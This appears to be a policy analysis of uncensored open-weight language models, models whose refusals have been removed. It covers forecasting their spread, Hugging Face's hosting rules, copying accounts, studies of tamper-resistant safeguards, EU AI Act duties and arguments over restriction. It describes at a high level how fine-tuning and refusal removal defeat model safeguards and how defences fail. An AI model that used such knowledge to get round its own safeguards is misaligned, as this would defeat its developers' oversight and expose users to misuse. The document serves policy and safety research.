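The easiest outcome to forecast is whether any uncensored version of a new model will appear. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found public derivatives for nine of the ten base models it examined, so a forecaster could predict 90% every time. A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if a version appears, 0 if not). If nine in ten new models get an uncensored version, always predicting 90% scores 0.09, and a diffusion model would have to score lower than that. A shorter deadline, such as seven days after the weights are released, would make the question harder and more useful.

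Forecasting how many uncensored models will appear is much harder, as the backtest shows. Originals and copies need separate forecasts because the number of originals depends largely on releases and tools, while the number of copies also depends on a few busy accounts. If the most productive of these stopped, copies could fall by about a third even if people uncensored as many models as before.

Use is even harder to forecast because there is no complete count of it. A test could use downloads in a model's first 90 days, its appearance in a popular registry, or the number of new applications that name it. These measures don't necessarily follow uploads. Applications grew months before the jump in originals, so even a perfect forecast of originals would have missed the growth in applications. Counts can also be capped. 10a Labs note that GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so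 the number of projects can appear to level off while it is still growing.

Nobody can yet score a forecast of harm from uncensored text models, such as expected users multiplied by an assumed rate of misuse, because no regular count of such harm exists. If investigators routinely recorded file hashes from seized computers, researchers could forecast the number of cases per year that involve a known uncensored model, although a rise might only mean that more investigators had started recording hashes.

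## Using lineage evidence in decisions about hosting and release

Hubs, developers and regulators can all use lineage evidence without an accurate forecast of how many uncensored models will appear. A developer's mistaken release is harder to undo than a hub's mistaken removal, because the hub can restore the repository but the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What Hugging Face's rules cover

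Hugging Face's content policy allows immediate action against content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Another clause, which ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026, requires uploaders to minimise the risk of people using their models to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face added this requirement after warnings from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The company must now enforce the requirement when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

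It is less clear whether the policy covers uncensored text models in general. Lin and colleagues consider uploading them a violation. But a chat model that will write malware on request is different from one built for that purpose, and thousands of uncensored models remain on the hub. Hugging Face's removal of the GLM-5.3 version advertised for hacking fits a narrower reading of the policy.

Lin and colleagues also write that Hugging Face acts on these models only after users report them. This fits Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), in which the company says it prefers to let users and uploaders resolve conflicts, "intervening only when necessary". As a result, some clear violations stay online. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models made explicitly to generate pornographic images of female celebrities,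 which the policy forbids.

In a July 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what it does to prevent such abuse. The letter cites a report that the company considers it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be true of the demonstrations users run on the site, but checking the names, cards and parents of repositories is much easier, and outside researchers have already done it for the whole hub.

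### Labels and lower rankings

According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, the policy lists "unranking" as well as removal. Unranking presumably makes a repository harder to find. On Hugging Face, repositories with the adult-content tag, "Not-For-All-Audiences", show visitors a notice that they can dismiss or turn off permanently.

The tag marks adult content, not missing refusals, so an uncensored coding model has no obvious reason to carry it. This partly explains why only 16.52% of the models on Lin and colleagues' list had the tag. But uploaders advertised about 30% of the models for adult role-play, so even if all the tagged models were among these, nearly half of the role-play models would lack the tag.

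A hub could use lineage records to add more relevant labels. It could automatically label GGUF copies of uncensored models as "uncensored" if they are quantized to 4 bits or more, since these copies usually behave like their parents. For fine-tunes and merges, whose behaviour is harder to predict, "descends from an uncensored model" would be more accurate. These labels would help companies avoid such models, but would also help people who want them find them.

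### Would it help to act on a few copying accounts?

10a Labs argues that changes at a few copying accounts would affect availability more than comparable action against producers, because three accounts made 4,205 of the repackaged copies, or 52%. One of the three has since left the hub, and the other two made 45% of the copies that remain.

The argument is convincing for models that already exist, because removing an original leaves its copies online, but it is weaker for future models. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies, 22% of the total, from one producer's originals. If that producer had never published, those copies wouldn't exist unless someone else had uncensored the same base models. The three copying accounts made an average of 17% each, so stopping that producer early could have prevented more copies than stopping a typical one of the three.

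The 52% also overstates how many models would become harder to run, because many originals have copies from several accounts. If copies were spread randomly across originals, with an average of 2.35 each, about 90% of originals would have at least one copy (1 − e^−2.35). Without the three accounts, the average would drop to 1.14 and that share to 68%, so about a quarter of the originals that had copies would lose all of them. The real figure could be higher if the three accounts mostly convert models that nobody else converts, or lower if they mostly convert popular ones.

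Other accounts can also remake the copies, and some are available elsewhere. If s is the share of copies removed, r the share that others remake and m the share available on another platform, the share that new users can no longer get is

s × (1 − r) × (1 − m).

Lin and colleagues found 33% of their models on other platforms, which gives a rough value for m. Nobody has measured r for uncensored text models. The closest example is Civitai's ban on models of real people. The site deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media. About two months later, users had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of the number deleted.

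| Copies remade by others (r) | Copies on another platform (m) | Copies lost to new users |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 52% |
| 10% | 33% | 31% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 33% | 3% |

For uncensored text models, r could be well above a tenth. Civitai's users could restore only models that someone had saved, but anyone can make a new compressed copy of a text model while the original is still online, and much of the conversion is automated. The largest copying account works partly from public requests, which users could send to other accounts instead. Counting how many of the departed account's 936 copies others have uploaded again would give a first estimate of r. Removal does not affect files that people have already downloaded.

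Suspending whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. The third-largest account had converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were uncensored, so suspending it would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. 10a Labs put the uncensored share of output at 80% and 74% for the two larger accounts, though a hub should recount before relying on these percentages.

Removing individual repositories would do less damage, but it requires accurate labels. If 95% of the labels in the 10a Labs study were correct, removing all 4,205 copies would take down about 210 repositories by mistake.

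### What a developer should assume before a release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that someone will soon remove its refusals, as apparently happened to GLM-5.3 within days.

A simple calculation shows why this assumption is safer than relying on the refusals. Let q be the probability that an uncensored version appears, U the expected harm if it does and R the expected harm if it doesn't. The expected harm of the release is

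qU + (1 − q)R.

Suppose the harm U is 100 if an uncensored version appears, the harm R is 10 if the refusals hold, and the probability q that an uncensored version appears is 0.9. The expected harm is then 91. A developer who assumes an uncensored version will appear estimates 100, which is about 10% too high, while one who assumes the refusals will hold estimates 10, about a ninth of the expected harm.

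Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should test a version with refusals removed and estimate its marginal risk. A high compliance rate alone isn't a reason to withhold the weights. The developer should also measure how much more capable the model becomes after further training on harmful material, since some people do this training in addition to removing refusals. Refusal training is still worthwhile because many people use the original version.

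### Safeguards that resist tampering

Developers would have less reason to assume the worst if they could make refusals difficult to remove, but so far they can't do this reliably. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. They tried nine ways of weakening each model's safeguards and excluded results in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method.

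Hossain and colleagues ran a worst-case test, searching 40 settings for each combination of model and method, so their results show what a persistent person can achieve, not what a typical uploader does. The worst case still matters because everyone else can download what one persistent person uploads.

Bengio and colleagues report a similar weakness in "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning.

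Keeping the knowledge out of the training data works better. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out texts related to biological threats. In the stricter version, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models' general abilities didn't decline.

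O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences. An uncensored version of a filtered model might therefore comply with requests for help with a biological weapon but lack the information to be useful.

There are several reasons for caution:

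- The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the original training data. Someone with a larger budget could continue the training.
- The models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. Another defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied information.
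- O'Brien and colleagues tested their own defence. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while tests by other researchers put the best at only several hundred.
- Filtering doesn't suit every subject. Bengio and colleagues write that it seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. A developer also can't remove the ability to write malicious code without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

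A developer should filter out dangerous material where this is practical, then test the finished model as if its refusals were gone. If the model without refusals would give people much more help with dangerous tasks than they can get elsewhere, the developer can keep the weights private, offer the model online, and still be able to block requests and correct mistakes.

### Legal duties of people who modify models

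Most people who remove refusals from a model probably have no duties as model providers under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, general-purpose models are normally those that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then the duties cover only the modification.

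Suppose Alder's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Someone who continued training all its weights would reach the threshold after about 5 trillion more. Even the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would be only 0.002% of the original training. Making a compressed copy requires little or no training.

The one-third figure is only a rule of thumb. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A lawyer could argue that removing refusals from a very capable model increases its systemic risk, even if it takes little computing power. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify "jailbreaking and related interventions" as substantial modifications. The Commission's guidelines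 aren't legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

Even if uploaders of uncensored models counted as providers, they might not have to disclose much. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) explains that providers of free open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a summary of training data. They don't have to say in either document that the model's refusals were removed. Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, have much stricter duties, including testing and reducing the risks, even if they publish the weights. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, so at present the law puts more pressure on the original developers of the most capable models than on the people who modify them.

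The EU has also banned AI practices involving non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados. The same amendments gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The bans apply to what people do with AI, whether or not the model has refusal training.

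Lineage records could help regulators find the derivatives of a high-risk model, see when they appeared and choose which ones to test. But the records don't show how much computing power a modification used or where the uploader lives, and most models list no parent. Regulators could ask hubs to require uploaders of derivatives to name the parent model, and to keep the lineage records of deleted models. This would make the records more complete, though people could still name a false parent.

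### Monitoring models without accusing the wrong people

A regulator can do much of the monitoring it needs without personal data. It could track the delay between a model's release and its first uncensored derivative, the number of new originals each month, and the abilities of a tested sample of models. Investigating individual accounts is riskier because the evidence is easy to misread.

A behaviour test can't show what an uploader intended, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. A parent link can be wrong, and the maker of a merge may not know that one of its ancestors was uncensored. Before a hub or regulator accuses anyone of removing safeguards, it should check the weights, test the model, look for a statement of purpose and let the uploader respond. Hugging Face users can appeal its decisions and can also take disputes to a certified outside body.

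Publishing account names can expose people even when the information is already public. 10a Labs used only public information and didn't try to identify anyone, but its report names accounts and gives one operator's occupation and country. Readers could harass the people listed, including any the classifier mislabelled. Totals and anonymous account numbers are enough for most research and policy purposes.

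Monitoring downloaders would be even more intrusive. Novelists and security professionals have lawful reasons to want uncensored models, and a record of their downloads could make them look like suspects. A hub should release such records only for a specific investigation with a proper legal basis.

### The dispute over restriction

People who favour restriction argue that hubs make misuse easier and should therefore help prevent it. eSafety compares hubs to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers". It has had some success with services that create fake nude images. After it issued a warning, a company withdrew three widely used services from Australia, where they had received about 100,000 visits a month. eSafety later reported that the services had returned under a new owner with added safeguards, so they seem to be safer than before. A regulator can't get the same result with downloaded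 weights, because nobody can add safeguards to a file on someone else's computer.

Opponents argue that restrictions have serious drawbacks and do little to stop determined people, who can download an ordinary model and remove its refusals with a single command. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. O'Brien and colleagues, who want to reduce misuse, also credit open models with improving transparency and research and making power less concentrated. Many studies of refusal removal also depend on open models, because researchers need uncensored versions to test detection and repair methods.

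Legal duties can burden researchers who do nothing harmful. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the Act's documentation requirements substantially burden ordinary machine-learning researchers, who must first work out whether the rules apply to them. Treating every removal of refusals as a substantial modification would extend this burden to more people.

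Hubs may also use their powers unevenly. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face removed AI models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left similar models of Joe Biden online. A system built to find and remove uncensored models could make it easier to suppress political speech, especially since some tests count a poem about Taiwan's sovereignty as harmful.

Much of the disagreement depends on how many misusers would give up if the easiest option disappeared. Suppose 900 casual and 100 determined people would misuse a group of models, and removing the models deters half of the casual misusers and none of the determined ones. The number of misusers falls by 45%. But if each determined misuser does ten times as much damage as a casual one, total harm falls by only 24%. If 20,000 people use the same models lawfully and half of them also give up, 10,000 people lose something useful to stop 450 misusers.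 Whether that is worth it depends on how serious the harm is.

Removal is easiest to justify when a model has a single harmful purpose, such as making sexual images of a particular person without consent, because hardly any lawful users lose access. For general uncensored text models, labels and lower rankings are easier to justify than removal until there is evidence that removal prevents harm. A hub could help provide that evidence by leaving a random half of newly uploaded uncensored originals out of its rankings for three months. Comparing the two halves would show whether this reduces downloads and new copies, or whether people find the models through other sites.
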